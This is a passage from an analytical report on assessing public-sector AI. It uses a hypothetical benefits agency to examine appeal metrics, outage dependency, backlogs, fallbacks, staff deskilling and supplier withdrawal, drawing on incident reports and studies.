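Appeal rates by group are most useful when calculated among people who were wrongly refused. Raw rates can mislead, because a group may appeal less often simply by suffering fewer errors. Suppose 60 of the 180 people wrongly refused need an interpreter. If 2 of those 60 appeal, and 16 of the other 120 do, the rates are 3 and 13 per cent. The agency would need to combine several months of samples to measure such a gap reliably. It could then try translated letters or a phone call and see whether the gap closes.

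Time to remedy should run from the original refusal until the full payment arrives. Starting at the appeal leaves out the weeks a claimant spent working out what had happened, and stopping at the panel's decision leaves out the wait for the money. The average can hide the worst cases, so the agency should also report how long the slowest tenth of claimants waited, and include people who are still waiting in its figures. A delay of a few days can matter. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average.

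The last measure is how many other people each reversal helps. Suppose that one fault, such as counting an employer's wages twice, causes 60 of the agency's 180 wrong refusals, and that 6 of the 15 people who rightly win their appeals were affected by it. If the agency pays only those who appealed, it corrects 8 per cent of its errors. If it also searches for other cases with the same fault and pays the remaining 54 people, it corrects 38 per cent without any extra appeals. An assessor can check whether the agency made such a search after each of its last 20 reversals.

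## What happens when the system goes down

On some days the benefits agency's tool will make no recommendations. How much that matters depends on what staff can do without it.

A very reliable system can still be the worst one to lose, because reliability describes only how rarely a system fails, while dependency describes how badly the service suffers when it does. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* lists 22 incidents and about 22 and a half hours of downtime for ChatGPT in the year to 3 September 2026, but someone who uses it to polish emails would barely notice. American air traffic control is the opposite case. Grech (2026), in *Six Days in November*, counts only three nationwide groundings of flights in US history. The latest was on 13 November 2026, when the Federal Aviation Administration reported 12,462 cancellations, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt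 Flights, Email and Banking* (2026).

An organisation can also depend on AI for one activity and not for another. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a blockchain that publicly records new programs and trades. On a day with an eight-hour outage of AI coding services, about a third fewer of them released a new trading program, and releases rebounded on the third day after. Programs already running traded as usual, since they have to react in milliseconds and can't wait for a language model. The blockchain doesn't record who uses AI, so Wu infers AI use from the timing. But a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation, because releases of non-trading programs did not fall.

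### Full outages, slow service and shared components

In a full outage, no request gets an answer, and staff soon know they need another way to work. When service is degraded, some requests fail or take too long, and staff can more easily put up with that for an entire afternoon. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) records 4 hours and 24 minutes of raised error rates, during which the worst verdict was that some users had problems.

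If an AI agent handles a claim in 20 steps, each with a 2 per cent chance of an unanswered request, and the software doesn't retry, about a third of claims will stall. Automatic monitoring won't always detect the problem. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's own AI service and found that automatic monitoring had detected about 74 per cent of them. The agency should therefore decide in advance what counts as "down". For example, staff could switch to the fallback whenever the tool finishes fewer than 30 claims in an hour, about half its normal rate.

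Sometimes the tool works but a service it shares with other systems has failed, such as a cloud host or the login service. Caseworkers who can't sign in lose access to both the tool and the claimants' files, so they may be unable to fall back on manual work.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other organisations, had a failure of this kind in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a timing fault in its automation erased the internet address of a widely used database in Virginia. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. The software that manages AWS's servers relied on the database and was left with more repairs than it could get through, and AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Callers to call centres that ran on AWS heard busy tones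 or silence, and some of the centres' agents couldn't sign in.

The outage reached British benefits administration. *Amazon Web Services* (Murray, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, lists the Department for Work and Pensions and the tax authority, HMRC, among four public bodies affected. The government did not yet know the cost. *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) reports that contracts and insurance give little relief in a widespread outage, so deployers can't easily pass such costs on. Even a large payout to the agency would not help a claimant who had missed her rent.

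### How long outages last

The best measurements of a shared failure in a public service come from hospitals, although the software at fault was not AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, and technicians had to repair each machine in person. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) were already scanning US hospitals' internet connections for signs of ransomware. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, they report detecting disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were directly involved in patient care, such as access to scans and fetal monitoring.

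About 58 per cent of the disruptions timed by scanning hospital networks ended within six hours, while 8 per cent lasted more than 48. If a hospital had planned for six hours, a disruption would have had roughly a four in ten chance of outlasting the plan. The study measures only how many hospitals were exposed to disruption and for how long, because scans from outside can't show whether staff managed on paper or whether patients were harmed.

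Recovery from an attack usually takes much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals operate under emergency procedures for an average of more than 24 days after a successful cyberattack.

Most AI service outages last hours. Wu's registry contains 709 disruptions of between one and 24 hours at 17 AI companies from January 2025 to October 2026, averaging about 3.6 hours. Outages may be getting more common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the firm Ookla counted the days when a service drew more than ten times its usual number of user complaints. Four major AI apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them at Claude. Complaints also rise when a service gains users, so the increase in failures is probably smaller.

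### Availability

Availability is the share of time that a component works. If it runs for an average of *U* hours between failures and takes an average of *R* hours to recover, then:

availability = *U* ÷ (*U* + *R*)

ChatGPT's downtime in the year to September 2026 corresponds to 99.7 per cent.

When a service needs several components at once, their availabilities multiply. Suppose the benefits agency needs its sign-in service (99.9 per cent), its cloud host (99.5 per cent) and the tool (99 per cent). If they fail independently, the combination is available for:

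0.999 × 0.995 × 0.99 = 0.984

The whole system is available 98.4 per cent of the time, so it is down for about 140 hours a year, compared with 88 hours for the tool alone. Whether the components fail independently makes a limited difference here. The total would be 88 hours if they always failed at the same time, and only slightly above 140 if they never did.

The length of each outage matters more, and the percentage doesn't show it. A total of 140 hours a year could mean 23 minutes every day, which the agency would hardly notice. But the tool could also fail on Monday morning and stay down until Friday evening, and a supplier that promised 98.4 per cent would still have about 36 hours of permitted downtime left for the rest of the year.

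### The backlog

A service with a queue does not recover when the system does. Let *D* be the length of the outage in working days, *a* the number of claims that arrive each day, *m* the number that staff can process by hand, and *c* the agency's daily capacity once the tool is back. The backlog at the end of the outage, and the number of working days it takes to clear, are:

backlog = *D* × (*a* − *m*)

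days to clear = backlog ÷ (*c* − *a*)

The agency receives 500 claims a day and staff can process 200 by hand, so a five-day outage leaves 1,500 waiting. If the agency can then process 550 a day, the backlog shrinks by 50 a day and takes 30 working days, or six weeks, to clear.

| Situation | Backlog | Working days to clear |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five-day outage | 1,500 | 30 |
| The outage lasts ten days | 3,000 | 60 |
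| Staff can process 300 a day by hand | 1,000 | 20 |
| Capacity afterwards is 600 a day | 1,500 | 15 |
| Capacity afterwards is 510 a day | 1,500 | 150 |

An agency that had trimmed its capacity to just above normal demand would still be clearing the backlog seven months later. Longer outages are also worse than they look in the table, because more people wait and each waits longer. Total waiting time grows with the square of the outage's length, from 26,250 claim-days for a five-day outage to 105,000 for a ten-day one.

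Who does that waiting depends on the order in which staff take claims. If they always take the oldest claim first, the delay spreads over everyone who applies in those seven weeks, and nobody waits more than three working days. If they handle each day's new claims first and use spare capacity for the backlog, 1,500 people wait 17.5 working days on average, and some wait seven weeks. Managers may well prefer the second method because the figures for new claims return to normal the day the tool comes back.

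Neither order takes account of need. A three-day delay is an annoyance for someone with a last pay cheque in the bank but can be a crisis for a parent with no savings whose rent is due. Staff under pressure also tend to pick the claims they can finish quickly, which pushes people with irregular wages or missing documents to the back. The agency could ask on the claim form how soon the person will run out of money. It would need to keep the answers where staff can read them without the tool, and make emergency payments to those who can't wait.

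### Business impact analysis

Organisations prepare for interruptions with a business impact analysis, in which they work out what they have to keep going and what that takes. They start with their activities rather than their software. The benefits agency pays existing awards, decides new claims, hears appeals and publishes statistics. Publishing statistics can wait a month. Existing awards can't go unpaid that long, but paying them doesn't involve the tool, so deciding new claims is the critical activity that depends on the tool.

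For each critical activity, the analysts then set the longest tolerable interruption. Suppose advice charities tell the agency that claimants start to miss meals or rent when a decision comes more than four working days late. That limit applies to each claimant's wait, which continues after the tool comes back. If the agency processes the oldest claims first, the longest wait is 0.6 times the length of the outage, so it could tolerate an outage of more than six working days. If it processes the newest first, it could tolerate barely half a day and would need a far more expensive recovery contract for the same tool.

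The recovery time objective is the target time for getting the activity running again. It should be set with some margin below the longest tolerable interruption, and the agency might choose three working days. The recovery point objective limits how much recent data the organisation can accept losing. If the agency copies its claims only at night, a failure in the late afternoon could wipe out nearly 500 applications. Those applicants would believe they had applied but would not be in any queue. The recovery point objective for claim forms should therefore be close to zero, but it can be looser for the tool's recommendations because the tool can produce them again.

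The next step is to list what the activity needs: people who know the rules, the original documents, telephones, a way to sign in, and a way to reach the supplier. Any of these may depend on the system that has failed. For the first three hours of the AWS outage, customers couldn't open a support case. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes a ransomware attack at a hospital in Dax, France, that cut off access to the records proving that surgical instruments were sterile, so surgeons had to cancel operations. A list of the equipment in the operating theatre would not have included those records.

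The last two steps are to choose a fallback that meets the targets and to rehearse it.

An AI impact assessment can use all of these figures, provided that it counts losses to the people affected. A company might rank interruptions by lost revenue, but a benefits agency loses no revenue when it pays nobody for a week. Its assessors should therefore treat the delay as an impact on claimants, with a scale (missed rent), a scope (1,500 people in the backlog) and a degree of reversibility. They can also make the targets conditions of approval. For instance, the agency could put the tool into use only after its staff have shown that they can process 200 claims a day without it.

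A better availability guarantee would not remove the need for these conditions, because a system can also become unavailable when officials decide to suspend it. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, give this as one reason for the continuity plan that Canada's directive required at its higher levels. A suspension can be worse than a breakdown. If the agency switches off a tool because it has been counting wages twice, staff have to redo the wrong refusals as well as process the new claims.

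### Choosing a fallback

Manual work is the most flexible fallback, because people can deal with claims that no rule foresaw, but staff can process only 200 claims a day this way, two-fifths of the demand. Some staff may manage better than expected. Wu cites research in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down. But manual work still needs email, files and networks. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft 365, the payroll and personnel service Workday, and Anthropic within two days in November 2026. Officials saw no evidence that the failures that month had a common cause, but an agency whose tool ran on Claude and whose staff sent each other forms by Outlook could still have lost both.

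A simpler rule could take over part of the work. Suppose the agency automatically approves any claim where the employer's figures show a wage far below the limit, and this covers 250 claims a day. Staff process 200 of the rest, so the backlog grows by only 50 a day. After five days it is 250 claims, which take five working days to clear instead of 30. If 2 per cent of the 1,250 automatic approvals are wrong, the agency pays 25 people in error but shortens the backlog by 1,250 claims, which seems well worth it. The rule should never refuse anyone, because refusals by such a crude rule would be hard to defend and nobody would have time to check them.

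A second model could in principle handle all 500 claims. How much protection it gives depends on what it shares with the first. Suppose that each model works 99 per cent of the time and each host 99.5 per cent, and that they all fail independently:

| Arrangement | Hours down a year |
|---|---:|
| One model | 131 |
| Two models on one host | 45 |
| Two models on separate hosts | 2 |

A second model on the same host helps when the first breaks, but both stop when the host does. Adding more models therefore could not bring total downtime below 44 hours.

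Deployers may not know which host a model runs on. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026, which Walker (2026) described as unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners" (Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026)). Anthropic may have been one of those partners, since it had arranged in May to use more than 300 megawatts of capacity at a SpaceX data centre in Memphis (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026)). A customer who kept Grok as a backup for Claude might not have known that both had computing capacity in the same city.

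It is still unclear whether the Memphis fault brought down Claude. Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure issue, OpenAI reported a routing error, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that some users suggested people locked out of Grok and Claude had crowded onto ChatGPT. If they were right, having a backup on a separate host isn't enough either, because the backup can fail when too many other people switch to it at once.

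A second model from the same provider is cheaper to arrange, but the evidence that it would help is mixed. About 96 per cent of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach a model, so another endpoint would usually have worked. But they left out incidents in the two most critical grades on Microsoft's severity scale, which presumably include wider failures. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records a wider failure, with more errors than usual across all of Anthropic's models for 1 hour and 18 minutes.

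Switching models also loses information. *ContinuityBench* (2026) reports that common routing software passes the current request to the new model without the earlier conversation. An agent that took over a claim at step 12 would have no record of the first 11 steps, and might write to the same employer twice. The second model will also make different mistakes, so the agency can't assume that its caseworkers would catch them as often as they caught the first model's. It should repeat the planted-error test with the second model before relying on it.

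Postponement needs no setup and is reasonable for short outages or for people who can wait. It works best alongside another fallback. When a security breach cut Yale New Haven Health off from its cloud-held radiotherapy plans for over a week, staff first worked out which patients an interruption would harm most. They treated those patients in a manual mode or sent them to another hospital with a matching machine, while the other patients had to wait, as *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes.

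### Rehearsal

The figure of 200 claims a day is a guess until staff have tried it. A rehearsal would be better evidence than a statement about how a service was designed. After the AWS outage disrupted some of HMRC's services, an MP asked how HMRC would run critical services through a major internet failure, and a minister replied that HMRC had designed its services to keep running (PublicTechnology).

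Turning off the tool for everyone for a day would be realistic, but it would leave a backlog of 300 claims that would take six working days to clear. The agency could instead take the tool away from a tenth of the staff. They would receive 50 claims and should finish 20 by hand, and the tool could process the other 30 the next morning. If they finish only 12, the agency's real manual capacity is nearer 120 claims a day, and a five-day outage would leave 1,900 people waiting. The exercise should last a full day, since people can work faster for an hour than they can all day. Some exercises should also take away sign-in or email.

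Rehearsals should include failures in which the system keeps responding but gives bad output. AWS had built its support centre to move to another region, and the move worked. It had also arranged for the centre to bypass the account system if that system stopped responding. But the account system returned invalid information instead, and the centre locked out legitimate customers. The agency could simulate this kind of failure by having the tool return blank or outdated recommendations during an exercise, to see how long staff take to stop using it.

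Staff should also practise returning to normal. In March 2026 Anthropic announced a fix for a Claude outage of 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the problem then came back, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude ‘Operational’ After International Outage* reports. An agency that had sent its extra staff home at the first announcement would have had to call them back. It is safer to keep the fallback going for a few hours and feed the backlog to the tool in batches. AWS's engineers similarly had to hold back new requests until their servers had caught up.

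## Loss of human skill and withdrawal by suppliers

The benefits agency's outage plan relies on staff processing 200 claims a day by hand. Suppose they could do this when they rehearsed the plan, but five years later a quarter of them have left without being replaced, and the rest process a third fewer claims by hand than they did at the rehearsal. Neither change would alarm a manager on an ordinary day, but together they cut manual capacity to 100 claims a day.

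A five-day outage now leaves 2,000 claims waiting instead of 1,500, and the backlog takes 40 working days to clear instead of 30. The total time claimants spend waiting rises by 71 per cent, from 26,250 claim-days to 45,000. Even if staff take the oldest claims first, the longest wait grows from three working days to four. The agency's claimants start to miss meals or rent if they wait longer than four days.

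The plan also assumes that the tool will come back, but the supplier may change it, retire it or lose the right to provide it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation erodes the human skills needed when it fails, and deals mainly with industrial plants. Designers often see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and also has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

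Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

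The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She also suspected that the systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

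This argument describes how skill decays but gives no rate. It also applies less to caseworkers than to pilots, because a caseworker has time to look up a rule. But evidence from aviation suggests that office work is vulnerable too. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand control held up fairly well, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Deciding a claim is almost entirely mental work. Benefit rules also change, so a caseworker who last worked by hand three years ago has never applied the rules introduced since then unaided.

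### What happened to colonoscopy

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres during the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the software only on some dates, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

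In these unaided examinations, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Another result makes lost skill a less certain explanation. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original 28.4 per cent, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the software helps and doctors had only got worse at working without it, the rate with the software should have been higher than the original. Something else may have lowered detection whether or not the software was on.

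A plausible explanation is that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors were therefore busier and may have seen different patients. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

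The fall was also uneven. Among the five women doctors, detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change within the margin of error. The two centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest, which would be expected if their autumn rates had been unusually high by chance. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software, which would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of ability.

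Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) reports that Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to treating the result as a reason to retreat from AI. Their letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, has the same title as the study. Three of the study's researchers replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating".

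A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

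| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, though the experience doctors gain over three years could hide a loss.

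The trials also measured different things. The Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. If so, it matters more for outages than for permanent withdrawal, because an outage affects staff who still rely on the tool, as in Poland, while staff have time to readjust after a permanent withdrawal.

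Evidence of deskilling is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* identified direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. People can also learn from a tool. Outside medicine, the customer-support agents kept up their faster pace when their AI assistant went down.

### Skills that nobody acquires

An experienced caseworker who is out of practice can probably recover the skill with a few weeks' work, but one who joined after the tool was introduced never had it and needs to be taught by someone who can still do the job. If 15 per cent of caseworkers leave each year and the agency replaces them, after five years 56 per cent of the staff will have joined since the tool was introduced.

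The colonoscopy studies provide little evidence on this, because the Polish doctors were all experienced and even the "inexperienced" Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. On a quiz afterwards, those randomly assigned an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Participants who asked it for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but they may have been keener learners anyway.

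One quiz after a single session can't show what a programmer will know after a year. But it suggests that an agency should let new caseworkers decide claims by hand before it gives them the tool. Work would be slower during training, but otherwise the agency would have nobody left who could decide claims without the tool once older staff retired.

### How suppliers change or withdraw a system

Developers routinely retire old models. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Businesses using the model through OpenAI's API had kept it in August, so a deployer needs to know which promises apply to its form of access.

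Sixty days is enough time to change a setting, but it leaves little time to check the replacement. The benefits agency would need nearly 2,500 files to repeat its planted-error test with about 370 errors at the tool's usual error rate of 15 per cent. Checking those files would take all of the caseworkers' reviewing time for about 25 working days. A rough test with 50 planted errors would take between three and four days.

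A model can also change under the same name. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. The June version added formatting marks around the code, which a person would ignore but which stopped another program from running it. The agency's letter software could fail in the same way if a new version of the model phrased its recommendations slightly differently.

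Prices and terms are hard to predict too. According to FedScoop, the US Department of Health and Human Services gave all its staff Claude in December 2025 under an offer of $1 per agency for a year. An agency can infer almost nothing from that price about what it will pay once its staff depend on the product. Willison (2026) describes how Anthropic repeatedly extended the period during which paid plans included a newer model, Fable 5. The extensions benefited customers but still made budgeting awkward.

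A failing supplier may give very little notice. When Humane sold most of its assets to HP in February 2025, owners of its AI Pin, a wearable assistant, had ten days before the company switched off the servers. Sanctions can interrupt a service even more abruptly. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner under new EU sanctions, and restored them about a week later after Nayara went to court. Those services were not AI, but an AI supplier would face the same legal pressure.

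For the benefits agency, permanent withdrawal is much worse than any outage. Staff can process only 100 claims a day manually, so the queue grows by 400 claims every working day until a replacement is ready. If that takes three months, 24,000 people will be waiting, and at 550 claims a day the agency would need two years to catch up.

### Two government orders in 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed all US federal agencies to "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology (Nextgov, *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Agencies had six months to remove the products, but FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes several that stopped using them within days. TechRadar covered the State Department's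 switch, and Satter and Rozen of Reuters reported the advice to HHS staff.

| Agency | Use of Claude | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding, by roughly 100 engineers | Moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and tested xAI's Grok |
| State | Internal chatbot with thousands of users | Switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with teething problems |
| HHS | Assistant for all staff | Disabled access, kept users' history and suggested ChatGPT and Gemini |
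| Office of Personnel Management | Early trial for summaries and drafting | Stopped at once |
| NASA | Two chatbots, one a pilot and one planned | Promised to meet the six-month deadline |

A Treasury spokesman said that the migration had "proceeded easily", and a source at the State Department thought the order vindicated its decision to build the chatbot on several models. These results are encouraging, but they mostly cover easy cases. Drafting and coding assistants are close substitutes for one another, and users notice if the new one is worse. None of these agencies had to replace a system that sorts thousands of claims according to tested thresholds. Agencies and contractors would have to rework their tools, data pipelines and prompts where Claude was embedded in other software, according to *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, by the law firm Taft.

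Some agencies may not have known everything they had to replace. FedScoop checked the public AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, but some entries in such inventories don't name the underlying model. HHS told its divisions to start by "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives", and to change nothing until it had clearer guidance.

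That caution turned out to be wise. A court paused the order on 26 March, after 27 days, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs federal purchasing, restored Anthropic's products to its catalogue (dates from GSA's statement). In August a judge ruled that the government-wide measures were unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's separate exclusion of Claude, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon had ordered Claude removed from its own systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An agency that finished migrating in March might have wanted to migrate back in April, but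 a defence supplier had good reason not to.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the second order, an export control directive received at 5:21pm on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from the company's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its other models kept working.

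Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days later, although customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it returned with a new safety filter, which flagged harmless coding requests more often, and that blocked requests would go to an older model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few organisations can have depended on it, but the same order a year after release could have been far more disruptive.

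### Exit plans, frozen versions and open models

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan for losing a technology supplier. For any service that supports a critical or important function, a firm must document, test and review an exit plan. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. Contracts for these services must also include a transition period in which the supplier continues to provide the service, and must ensure that the firm can recover its data if the supplier becomes insolvent.

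DORA doesn't cover a benefits agency, but the agency could adopt the same rules. The testing requirement is the most useful part, since an untested plan may name an alternative that can't do the job. A transition period helps when a supplier retires a system or disputes the price. It would not have helped on 12 June, when the supplier had no choice, and it helps little if the supplier is bankrupt and can't pay its engineers.

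Keeping prompts, records and test cases outside the supplier's system takes little effort and helps in nearly every case. The test cases are probably more useful than the prompts, because prompts tuned for one model may work badly with another, while a file of closed claims with known answers can be used to test any replacement.

A contractual right to a frozen version of the model would protect the agency from unannounced changes in its behaviour. But the agency would miss improvements and security fixes, and the model would gradually fall behind changes in benefit rules. The supplier would have to keep old software running for one customer and would presumably charge for it. Unless the agency holds a copy it can run itself, it would also lose the model if the supplier went out of business.

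Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, avoid that last problem. After the June withdrawal, Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that businesses consider open models they can own or avoid the newest ones. An agency with its own copy can keep it unchanged for years, but must pay for hardware and for people to run and secure the model. If it rents the hardware, that supplier could also withdraw. Ownership might not help against an order like the one in February, since a government can forbid its agencies to use software already on their servers.

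A small open model may be most useful as a standby for the simplest claims while the agency arranges something better.

### How much skill to keep

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator. The benefits agency could have each caseworker spend one day a month without the tool. If capacity is proportional to staff, this would reduce it from 550 claims a day to about 530, which is still more than the 500 that arrive. The agency would have less spare time for second reviews, and it should suspend the practice while it clears a backlog. It is unknown whether one day a month is enough to keep manual capacity at 200 claims a day, so the agency should count how many claims caseworkers finish on those days.

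Alternatively, a tenth of the staff could work by hand all year. This would use about twice as much capacity, and those people could process only 20 claims a day in an outage. But they would know the current rules and could teach everyone else, so a small permanent team becomes attractive once most caseworkers have never worked without the tool.

Practice without the tool is harder to justify when the tool protects the person being served. If software helps a doctor find adenomas, a patient examined on a day without it may have one missed that the software would have caught. Simulation avoids this risk, and caseworkers can train on closed claims at little expense. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommends using them to teach general problem-solving strategies.

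Preserving every skill would be wasteful. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and can give more attention to the other parts. They call this "skill reallocation", compare it to the effect of calculators and autopilot, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring clinicians' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it.

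Losing some abilities seems acceptable, provided the organisation decides which ones. The benefits agency can let its caseworkers forget how to calculate an award by hand, because a spreadsheet can do it, but it can't so easily replace someone who can read six months of irregular payslips and judge whether a family qualifies. If the agency decides that keeping manual capacity at 200 costs too much and accepts 100, it should put 100 in the outage plan and set aside enough emergency money for a backlog of 2,000 claimants.

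## How the four properties affect one another

If the benefits agency's caseworkers forget how to decide claims by hand, outages will cause longer backlogs. The caseworkers will probably also get worse at spotting wrong refusals, because both tasks require judging a claim from the original documents. An assessor filling in a form with a separate box for each property would record the longer backlogs under dependency and could easily miss the drop in detection.

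### Where one property relies on another

Override depends on detection. Caseworkers who detect 40 per cent of wrong refusals will not reverse the other 60 per cent, even if they have full authority to do so.

Contestability depends on records as well as reasons, because the appeal panel cannot confirm that the tool misread a wage unless the agency kept the payslip and a log of what the tool read.

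Staff need the same skills to detect an AI system's failures and to run the service without it. Participants in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, an interview study on health care, worried about services that staff could no longer run without AI. They worried much less where people still reviewed the AI's decisions or where the service deliberately maintained human skills. Reviewing decisions can also keep staff in practice, but only if they work from the original documents.

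Stopping the system is a realistic option only if the service can run without it. Suppose an update makes the tool wrongly refuse 30 extra people a day. If staff can process 200 claims a day by hand, stopping the tool prevents those 30 refusals but adds 300 people a day to the queue, so a manager could reasonably leave the faulty tool running. With the simple approval rule as a fallback, only 50 people a day would join the queue, and stopping would be much easier to justify.

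### The combined calculation

Let *w* be the number of wrong refusals the tool recommends, *H* the caseworkers' hit rate, *a* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed. If the agency corrects every wrong refusal that a caseworker disputes, the number left at the end is:

*w* × (1 − *H*) × (1 − *a* × *s*)

For the agency, that is 300 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.83), or 165 people a month. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time and then all three together.

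| Change | Wrong refusals after review | Corrected on appeal | Remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 180 | 15 | 165 |
| Share who appeal rises from 10% to 30% | 180 | 45 | 135 |
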